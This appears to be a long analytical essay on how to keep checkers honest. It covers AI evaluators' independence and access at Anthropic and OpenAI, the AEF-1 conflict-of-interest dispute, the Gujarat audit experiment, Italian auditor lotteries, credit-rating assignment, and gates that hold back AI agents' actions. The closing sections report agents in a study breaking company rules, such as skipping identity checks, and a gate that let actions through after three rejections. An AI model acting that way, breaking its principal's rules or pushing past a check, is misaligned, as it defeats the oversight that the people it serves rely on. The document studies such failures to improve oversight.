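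A verifier that passes a dangerous model keeps its fee, at least until someone discovers the mistake, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. The insurer also has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because a rival could then win the client with a lower price. An insurer that hires a technical expert to examine a developer will therefore usually want an accurate answer. The expert works for the insurer, although the developer still pays for the examination through its premium.

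LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, gives another reason to think that insurers would invest in safety. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits when any of the houses is made safer, so it has more reason to pay for the work. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

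The developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers compete for clients too. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $10 million a year, and five insurers make honest estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of $2 million. The lowest estimate averages about $7.7 million. If each insurer charges what it estimates and the developer picks the lowest price, the developer pays too little, just as the purchasing agent gets too favorable a verdict. But the winning insurer loses about $2.3 million a year on average, so it has to allow for this effect or go out of business, whereas a verifier that gives the most lenient of five verdicts has no such loss.

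This correction is slow when claims are rare. A developer with a 2 percent chance of causing a large loss in any year has about a 90 percent chance of causing none in five years. A manager who sells cheap policies with few safety conditions may collect bonuses throughout that time and leave before the first claim.

The greater difficulty is that the worst losses could exceed everything an insurer owns. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $2 billion, and a $3 million audit would halve the risk of an accident:

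| Accident | Chance each year | Yearly saving to everyone from the audit | Yearly saving to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million loss | 2% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion loss | 0.1% | $50 million | $1 million |

The insurer would buy the audit to prevent the smaller accident but not the larger one, although the larger one matters ten times as much. In practice the policy would probably have a limit well below $2 billion, which would widen the gap. An insurer also pays only if a court holds the developer liable or the developer settles, so harm that nobody can trace to a model won't affect the insurer's decisions.

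Private insurers have been reluctant to take on these risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies and lacking data on how often losses happen and how large they are. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply this data. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that would hit many policies at once. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, under which private insurance and a pool funded by reactor operators cover nuclear accidents.

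A backstop would make insurance available, but the insurer would still not count losses above its share, so the government would have to demand checks for those. CSIS also recommends licensing verifiers, which suggests that insurance and licensed verifiers can work together. An insurer needs someone to inspect the developer, and a verifier hired by the insurer has less reason to please the developer.

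Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure each other through a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms do. Each company would have a reason to monitor its rivals and the expertise to do it. But competitors are unlikely to open their most valuable research to one another, and they might agree on lenient standards. Their combined assets could also be too small to cover the damage.

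In all of these schemes, somebody else's money would improve the checker's incentives when losses are moderate. Nobody has tried compulsory insurance for frontier AI, so its advantage over licensed verifiers is still theoretical.

### Outside assessment without a fee

Developers already invite outsiders to test their models, and payment is often a small part of the arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment, free use of its models or both. Some assessors decline it, and the compensation does not depend on the test results.

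A flat fee removes the reward for a favourable verdict on the current job, as the advance fee in the ratings model does. But the contract excerpts OpenAI published required assessors to submit their research to the company for written approval before publication. They also defined confidential information to include the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. An honest assessor under such a contract could still have no right to publish an unfavourable result.

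The embedded assessments of late 2026 gave assessors more freedom. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

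Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

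Readers know METR's verdict and that much of the evidence is missing, which is better than not knowing that a check took place. But they can't test the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters more than it would if it could publish everything.

OpenAI's pilots involve four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of them in unusual detail:

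- Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- OpenAI must approve the individual staff members, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
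- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally must stay out of the public version.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI keeps some control over who does the checking, what evidence they see and who reads the result, so a table of fees would make Transluce look more independent than it is. OpenAI also shapes what assessors look at. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication.

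Apollo's terms deal with suppression more directly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

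Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, so critics wanted more access than the company provided. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Von Arx objects that the assessments are narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

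Restricting an assessor's conversations with employees could do more damage than paying the assessor a fee, because employees can point out things the assessor wouldn't know to look for in documents.

### The dispute over AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outsiders evaluate AI. Under the standard, the company that provides the system must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

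The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an environmental monitor with similar links to oil companies.

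These links are a reason for more disclosure, but they don't show what verdict a donor would want. A donor with shares in one developer might welcome a mild report on it and harsh ones on its rivals, while a donor who gives out of fear of AI might prefer harsh reports on every developer. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify any verdict that an evaluator softened, and says he is concerned more with the structure and whether the public can trust it than with any individual's intentions.

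People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1. His second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard has several gaps. The clearest is in the checklist, which asks about simultaneous employment and so can miss an evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also criticizes the standard for not requiring disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies, and says it cannot address evaluators' hopes of future access.

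One member of the METR team that worked at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate but did not reveal the talks. METR disclosed them separately and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The case is good evidence that the checklist is too narrow, but it gives little reason to think METR was hiding anything.

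METR's own policy uses a broader test than the checklist. Staff should write down every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. That can cover a job offer, a sister at the company or a donor's shares without listing them in advance. But the evaluator applies the test to itself, and the experiments with auditors showed that people are poor judges of their own bias. A fixed question about the past four years would be cruder, but evaluators would find it harder to explain away a conflict.

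Goodfire is assessing models at OpenAI, whose competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the assessment looks much like contract work, since the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

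Stricter rules on assessors' past jobs would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Auditing a frontier model does not always seem to take the skill needed to build one. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with problems such as its sample size and framing, and finding those problems did not require the ability to train a model. *The Inspector* therefore seems to overstate the difficulty when it argues that auditing and building take the same skill, which would make independent oversight impossible. Still, a ban on hiring former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A ban on joining the assessed company for a year or two after an assessment would exclude fewer of them, and it would address the more worrying case, in which the company can offer a reward. The pilot protocols in OpenAI's *Our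 first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on cool-off periods.

### Why access can work like a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to unreleased models and internal data. That access makes the evaluator's reports worth reading, which helps it attract donors and staff, and the company can withhold access next time. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

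Suppose access to one developer is worth $1 million a year to an evaluator in grants and influence. The developer is 90 percent likely to invite the evaluator back after a mild report and 60 percent likely after a harsh one, so a harsh report costs the evaluator $300,000 on average. A paid auditor at risk of losing a $1 million client would face the same pressure, but the evaluator's accounts would show no payment from the developer.

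Access can be harder for an evaluator to replace than a fee. An auditor that loses one client out of 100 can find another, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them may lose a quarter of its most important work. A government or an insurer can pay the fee instead, but neither can give an evaluator access to OpenAI unless the law requires OpenAI to provide it.

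The pressure to soften a report may be even stronger for a conscientious evaluator. Someone who would never soften a report for money might do so to remain able to prevent a disaster later. An evaluator could sincerely believe that this year's report must be mild so that they can find something more serious next year, and could make the same decision every year.

Some evidence suggests that companies invite their critics back. In May, METR said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and by August METR had staff inside the company for an assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed that assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it covered were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Redwood Research also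 reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI later chose METR for an embedded assessment.

These cases suggest that one critical report does not necessarily end an evaluator's access. A company that wants the public to trust its evaluators has a reason to keep one that sometimes disagrees with it. But METR is the best known of these evaluators, and dropping it would attract attention. A company might drop a smaller group without anyone noticing, and nobody can see the criticisms that evaluators decided to leave out.

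Evaluators can reduce the pressure to please developers by publishing the terms of their access and every refusal, as Transluce plans to do. If a company then drops an evaluator that criticized it, outsiders can at least see the order of events. A law requiring developers to give licensed verifiers access would go further, because verifiers would not have to be agreeable to get it. But if the law let developers choose among verifiers, a developer could still give next year's audit to a different one.

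## Assigning checkers instead of letting the checked party choose

A developer could not take next year's audit to a friendlier verifier if somebody else made the choice. *Assignment* means that someone other than the supervised agent, or a random draw, picks the checker. Several reforms that sound similar leave the choice where it was:

| Reform | What it changes | What the checked party can still do |
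|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The checker has to leave after a fixed term | Choose the next checker |
| Licensing | Only approved checkers may work | Choose the most lenient one on the list |
| Central payment | The fee comes from a common fund | Choose which checker gets the fund's money |
| Assignment | An outsider or a lottery picks the checker | Withhold evidence or offer a bribe |

Assignment can be combined with any method of payment. For example, the factory that pays a fee to the city's safety inspector already has an assigned checker. In principle, assignment ends shopping and removes the main reason for catering, since checkers no longer lose clients by giving harsh verdicts. The best test of whether it works in practice took place at factories in western India.

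### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the licence of an auditor who files false reports.

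Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

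Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try out a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
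3. Engineering colleges carried out *back-checks*, which are second, independent checks of a sample of a checker's verdicts. They repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

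The colleges held a different kind of licence and never audited plants like these, so none of the plants were clients they had to please. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with honest measurements in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, whereas only 19 percent of back-checks fell in that range. Bunching can be innocent if plants clean up just enough to comply, but then the back-checks would have bunched too. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

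Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the same firms reporting more honestly, rather than only from better auditors joining the scheme.

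Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a cut of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically unclear.

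The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the share was below 10 percent. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average fall in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

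### Four changes at once

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not which part was responsible, because every plant under the new rules lost both the choice of auditor and the power to pay one. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part on its own.

The accuracy bonus probably made auditors more honest. At the plants under the new rules, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year, and then gradually fell again. There was no such jump at the plants under the old rules. However, something else could have changed at the plants under the new rules when the bonus began.

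The higher fee would probably have had little effect on its own. Honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average. An auditor who kept inventing readings would therefore have earned more than one who started measuring, at least until the fabrication was discovered.

The other parts also seem to depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If auditors were assigned at random but the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, they still couldn't afford to do the job.

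### More inspections or better ones

The same project also tested whether more checks would help. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to make extra inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, gave preliminary results. Inspections rose from about two to about four a year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations. Pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

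The true effects of the audit reform and the extra inspections could be similar, since the estimate of 0.21 for the audits had a margin of error of about 0.19. The later analysis of why the inspections did so little is more informative than the contrast between the two reforms. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) conclude that the extra inspections only slightly increased compliance, and they attribute this to poor targeting.

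When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits about half of them less than once a year and may visit those it expects to pollute most ten times a year. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the extra inspections cost plants about half as much as normal ones, because a smaller share of them were at extreme polluters.

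So random selection was part of a successful way to assign auditors but a poor way to decide which plants to inspect. A plant that can't choose its auditor can't take advantage of knowing which ones are lenient. Picking plants at random, however, ignores whatever the regulator knows about which ones are dirty. Some back-checks should probably be random, so that no auditor feels safe, while others could target auditors whose readings bunch suspiciously just below the limit.

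### Italian auditors chosen by lottery

No later field experiment appears to have tested the parts of the Gujarat package separately. The closest substitute is an Italian reform that changed who chose the auditor but not the rules on pay. Italian towns need an auditor to approve their budgets. The town council used to choose the auditor, though in practice the mayor decided. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this with a computerized random draw from a list of accountants. The first draws took place in December 2012, although Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

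A town came under the new rule when its auditor's three-year term ran out. Those dates depended on accidents of history, so researchers can compare towns that switched early with similar ones that switched later. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, did this for 5,603 towns. The draw broke many of the ties between auditors and mayors:

- The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent.
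- The share reappointed for a second term fell from 57 to 1 percent.
- The share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 to 1 percent.

After the switch, towns increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. Local property tax revenue rose by more than 20 percent, mainly because towns taxed more property rather than raising rates. The effects were larger where the old auditor had been in a first term, which is some evidence of catering, since only first-term auditors could be reappointed.

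Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and towns were more likely to appear financially distressed. They take this as a sign that the new auditors stopped towns from making their finances look healthier than they were. To support this, they compare the accounts with Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit appears in many kinds of genuine figures. After the reform, the accounts of towns in central and southern Italy moved closer to the predicted pattern, although those of Italian towns as a whole did not.

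The two papers define a surplus differently, but that may not explain their opposite results. Vannutelli's estimate looks more reliable. Barone and colleagues' comparison group included towns in autonomous regions, which Vannutelli left out because those regions set their own budget rules. Surpluses in Barone and colleagues' data also range from about −21,000 to 52,000 euros per resident, with an average of 22 euros, so a few unusual towns could have had a large influence on their estimate. Vannutelli capped the extreme values.

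A stricter auditor can make a town's accounts look worse by exposing problems, or better by making the town fix them. In Gujarat, researchers could use the back-checks to distinguish honest reporting from real improvement. Italy had no equivalent, so researchers have to infer the difference from the accounts.

Besides taking the choice away from mayors, the reform practically ended reappointment and brought almost 14,000 new auditors onto the list. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw produced one of these newcomers. Larger towns, which had to use experienced auditors, also improved, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The reform is good evidence that assignment can work without central payment, but weaker evidence on whether the benefit came from having a stranger as auditor or from removing the auditor's hope of being rehired.

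### Why an assigned checker can still take a bribe

An assigned auditor has no client to lose, but a plant can still offer money for a clean report. The economist Jean Tirole set out this problem in 1986 in a model of collusion between a checker and the party it checks. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The supervised agent knows something that would reduce its pay, for example that a job is easier than it looks.
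2. The checker sometimes finds proof. It can hide the proof but can't forge it.
3. If the checker reports the proof, the principal pays the agent less.
4. The agent will therefore pay the checker up to the amount at stake to keep quiet.

Suppose a builder charges $10,000 to dig foundations in rock but would get only $6,000 for digging in soft ground. The ground is soft, and the inspector finds out. The builder will pay up to $4,000 to keep this secret. The principal can promise the inspector more than $4,000 for proof that the ground is soft, or can bring the two prices closer together so that the builder has less to hide. Both remedies cost something, and the principal has to weigh that cost against having no inspector.

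A secret payment is risky, so a dollar in bribes may be worth less than a dollar to the inspector. If it is worth only 50 cents, a reward of just over $2,000 is enough. Assignment helps lower that value, because strangers have less reason to trust each other with a secret and can't hide the payment in years of ordinary business. This makes bribery more expensive, but it is still possible.

A reward for finding faults can also tempt a checker to invent them. Tirole's model excludes this possibility by assuming that nobody can forge proof. In practice, a plant that can't dismiss its auditor would have little defence against an invented violation. A back-check protects against this too, since it can expose readings that are too high as well as too low.

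### How large the penalty has to be

Let *b* be the bribe, *q* the chance of a back-check, and *P* the penalty if the back-check exposes a false report. An auditor who takes the bribe gains *b* and loses *q* × *P* on average. Honesty pays better when:

*q* × *P* > *b*

The penalty must therefore be larger than *b* / *q*. With back-checks of 20 percent of reports, as in Gujarat, it has to be more than five times the bribe, and with back-checks of 5 percent, more than 20 times.

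If a plant offers an auditor 10,000 rupees to invent a reading, and the auditor saves another 26,000 by not measuring, the gain is 36,000 rupees. The penalty then has to exceed 180,000 rupees, or four audit fees. In the second year of the experiment, the highest and lowest pay differed by only 17,500 rupees per audit, so an auditor would have had to lose that amount on more than ten audits to face such a penalty, although losing a licence could cost more.

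Auditors reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules even in the first year, when there was no stated penalty. The auditors may have expected the regulator to use the back-checks against them eventually. Some plants may also have been slow to approach an auditor they didn't know.

An auditor's chance of being caught grows with the number of false reports, but each additional one raises it by less. An auditor who falsifies three reports has a 49 percent chance that at least one of them will be back-checked. After ten the chance is 89 percent, and an eleventh adds only two percentage points. If the only penalty is losing the licence, an auditor who has already falsified ten reports has little reason to stop, so the penalty should grow with each false report that the back-checks find.

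The simple condition also assumes that back-checks are always right. Emissions are fairly easy to measure twice, though they vary from day to day. Many verdicts depend on judgement, and two honest checkers may disagree. Let *d* be the chance that a back-check contradicts a false verdict and *e* the chance that it contradicts an honest one. Honest checkers now risk the penalty too, and the condition becomes:

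*q* × (*d* − *e*) × *P* > *b*

With *q* at 20 percent, *d* at 95 percent and *e* at 5 percent, the penalty has to be about 5.6 times the bribe. If *d* is 60 percent and *e* is 30 percent, it rises to about 17 times the bribe, and an honest checker would lose as much on average to mistaken penalties as the bribe was worth. Back-checks are therefore much better suited to a repeatable test, such as one of whether a model gives a dangerous answer, than to an opinion on whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

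The scoring method can also hide errors. In Gujarat, the accuracy score averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative. An auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high by the same amount could therefore get a perfect score. Averaging the sizes of the errors, regardless of sign, would prevent this.

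The back-checkers also need oversight. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. If an auditor can pay a back-checker to confirm a false reading, the penalty no longer deters false readings.

### Section 939F

The United States came close to assigning credit raters after the 2008 financial crisis. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board should pick the agency that gave each structured finance product its first rating. The Senate passed a version of this in May 2010. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the text, under which a rating would have worked as follows:

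1. The issuer applies to a new Credit Rating Agency Board and may not ask an agency directly.
2. The board picks a qualified agency by a published method, such as a lottery or rotation, that takes no account of the issuer's preference.
3. The agency can refuse if it explains why in writing, and the board then picks another.
4. The issuer pays the agency a reasonable fee.
5. At least once a year, the board evaluates each agency, partly by how the rated securities performed and how accurate its ratings were compared with those of its rivals. The board can give more work to agencies that do well.

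Investors' representatives would have held a majority of the board's seats. Issuers and rating agencies would each have had at least one.

The design left a gap because the issuer could buy more ratings after receiving the assigned one. A bank disappointed with its first rating could have added two better ones from agencies it chose. It would have had to identify which rating was which when mentioning them in public, but the text did not expressly require it to publish the assigned rating. The plan also covered only structured products, so an agency might still have been lenient with a bank that brought it other business.

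The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, postponed the decision. Section 939F required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea for up to two years and then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which in practice let the SEC choose not to set one up. The SEC was to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one.

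The rating agency DBRS objected that a central system for hiring raters was neither necessary nor appropriate, and described the agencies that would qualify as an "elite cadre". DBRS had issued about 3 percent of outstanding structured finance ratings, compared with 94 percent for the three largest agencies. It might have gained from a lottery, so it was not obviously objecting to protect its market share.

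The SEC raised further difficulties in its request for comments. Agencies guaranteed a fixed share of the work might stop competing on quality. Investors might distrust a rating because of how the agency was selected, or might think the government stood behind it. The Senate's text required a disclaimer on every assigned rating to prevent that last misunderstanding.

The SEC's staff received 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff's December 2012 report weighed an assignment system, other ways of paying the agencies, and changes to an existing SEC program that encourages agencies the issuer has not hired to publish their own ratings. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*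 (2012) described this as a call for more research before any decision.

The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on May 14, 2013, with one panel on each option. No assignment system followed, although the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* still contains the instruction to create one. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identified seven alternative ways to pay raters, none of which had been implemented.

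Politics is probably part of why so few such reforms exist. Vannutelli suggests that they are rare because both auditors and the parties they audit lobby against them. Many investors would benefit from better ratings, but each would gain only a little. Italy passed its reform during an emergency, and in December 2019 its larger towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

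### What assignment costs

An issuer or a mayor may prefer a checker because it is lenient or because it understands the work. Assignment stops them from choosing for either reason, and losing the checker's expertise can make the check worse. Suppose a specialist chosen by the client finds 95 percent of faults but keeps quiet about a fifth of those, and so reports 76 percent of all faults. A randomly assigned checker who finds 85 percent and reports nearly all of them does better, but one who finds only 70 percent does worse even if they report every fault they find.

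In an updated summary of the study, Vannutelli reports larger benefits where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that this trade-off is real. Italy limits the loss by requiring more experience for larger towns. An accountant needs two years' certification to enter the draw for the smallest towns, but ten years and two earlier appointments for those above 15,000 inhabitants. Where a checker needs time to learn the client's business, as a financial auditor does, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year, though a longer assignment also gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

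Assignment can also weaken a checker's effort if the checker will get the same amount of work next year however well it works. Payment in advance also weakens effort in Bolton and colleagues' model. The Gujarat bonus and the Senate's annual evaluations were meant to correct this. The bonus could work quickly because a back-check took place within weeks, but with bonds it may take years to find out which rating agency was careless.

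Finally, the checked party can try to influence whoever assigns the checkers. The Senate's board would have had a majority of investors, but some investors also want generous ratings. A lottery is harder to influence than a board if an independent body runs it. In most of Italy, local offices of the national interior ministry draw the names by computer in a public session. In Sicily, city councils run the draw themselves, which Vannutelli thinks raises the risk of illicit acts.

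Refusals are another possible way around a lottery, but there is no sign so far that Italian towns use them to avoid strict auditors. The Italian draw produces three names in order, and if the first person declines, the job goes to the second, so a mayor might press an unwelcome auditor to decline. About 20 percent of those drawn first do decline, but the best predictor is how far away they live, and refusals are unrelated to the state of the town's finances.

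For AI developers, the greatest practical problem is the small pool of checkers. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and some of them would have to be excluded from a draw because of investments or job offers. Italy, by comparison, has over 150,000 accountants authorized to audit. Routine checks on a software agent are closer to the Italian case, since a program could draw from many verifiers for each order.

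Even with only four evaluators to draw from, an AI developer could no longer drop one for writing a harsh report, because the report would not affect the next draw. A regulator could also have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But the developer would still decide what the assigned evaluator could see unless the law guaranteed access.

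## Keeping the choice of checks out of an agent's hands

A regulator may need a new law before it can see an AI developer's files. A firm that puts a software agent to work is in a stronger position, because it can usually decide in code what the agent may do, spend and see. Each of the five powers over a check calls for a different design:

| Design | Power it takes from the agent | What the agent can still do if nothing else changes |
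|---|---|---|
| A gate that runs the check before the action takes effect | Whether and when | Pick a lenient checker |
| A policy that picks the checker according to risk | Who checks | Make a risky order look like a safe one |
| A separate budget for checks | Who pays, on what terms | Spend the budget on repeated verdicts |
| Evidence from system records | What evidence the checker sees | Act where the system keeps no records |
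| Verdicts sent straight to the principal | Who sees the verdict | Avoid a check that it expects to fail |

### Stopping an action until a check has passed

A *gate* is a point where an action cannot proceed until a check has passed. The payment service in the purchasing example has one, because it releases no money until a check has passed. A register of past verdicts is not a gate. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a design document for the blockchain, calls the records under ERC-8004 "useless for interdiction" because they come after the agent has acted.

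A gate works best in software that the agent cannot override. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent whose surrounding software decides when to stop and ask the developer. In a small test with 11 file changes, an AI judge ruled that four needed a cautious developer's approval. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two that did not need approval. Claude Code, which had the same preferences only as written instructions, stopped for two of the four.

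In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how a gate affects an agent's work. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled 50 airline and 115 online-shop tasks for simulated customers, three times each. In one set-up, their actions took effect immediately. In another, the same model first checked each action against the company's rules and returned rejected actions with a reason. A task counted as safely completed only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule, such as the one requiring an identity check.

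| Model and tasks | Completed, no review | Completed, with review | Safely completed, no review | Safely completed, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Review multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 and achieved very little, although Sah and colleagues report that the reviewer stopped up to 94 percent of the actions that broke a rule. They attribute the poor results to the agents' inability to find a permitted route after a block. The agents recovered in 21 percent of cases on the simpler tasks and almost never on the harder ones.

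That explanation seems incomplete. GPT-OSS-20B finished only about 23 percent of airline tasks without review, so a recovery rate of 21 percent means that blocks caused it to fail few additional tasks. It also broke a rule in nearly all the tasks it completed under review. The system let an action through after three rejected attempts, which is a serious flaw in a gate. But this happened in only 28 of the runs with a reviewer, and only one of those succeeded, so the reviewers must have approved most of the violations that a later audit found.

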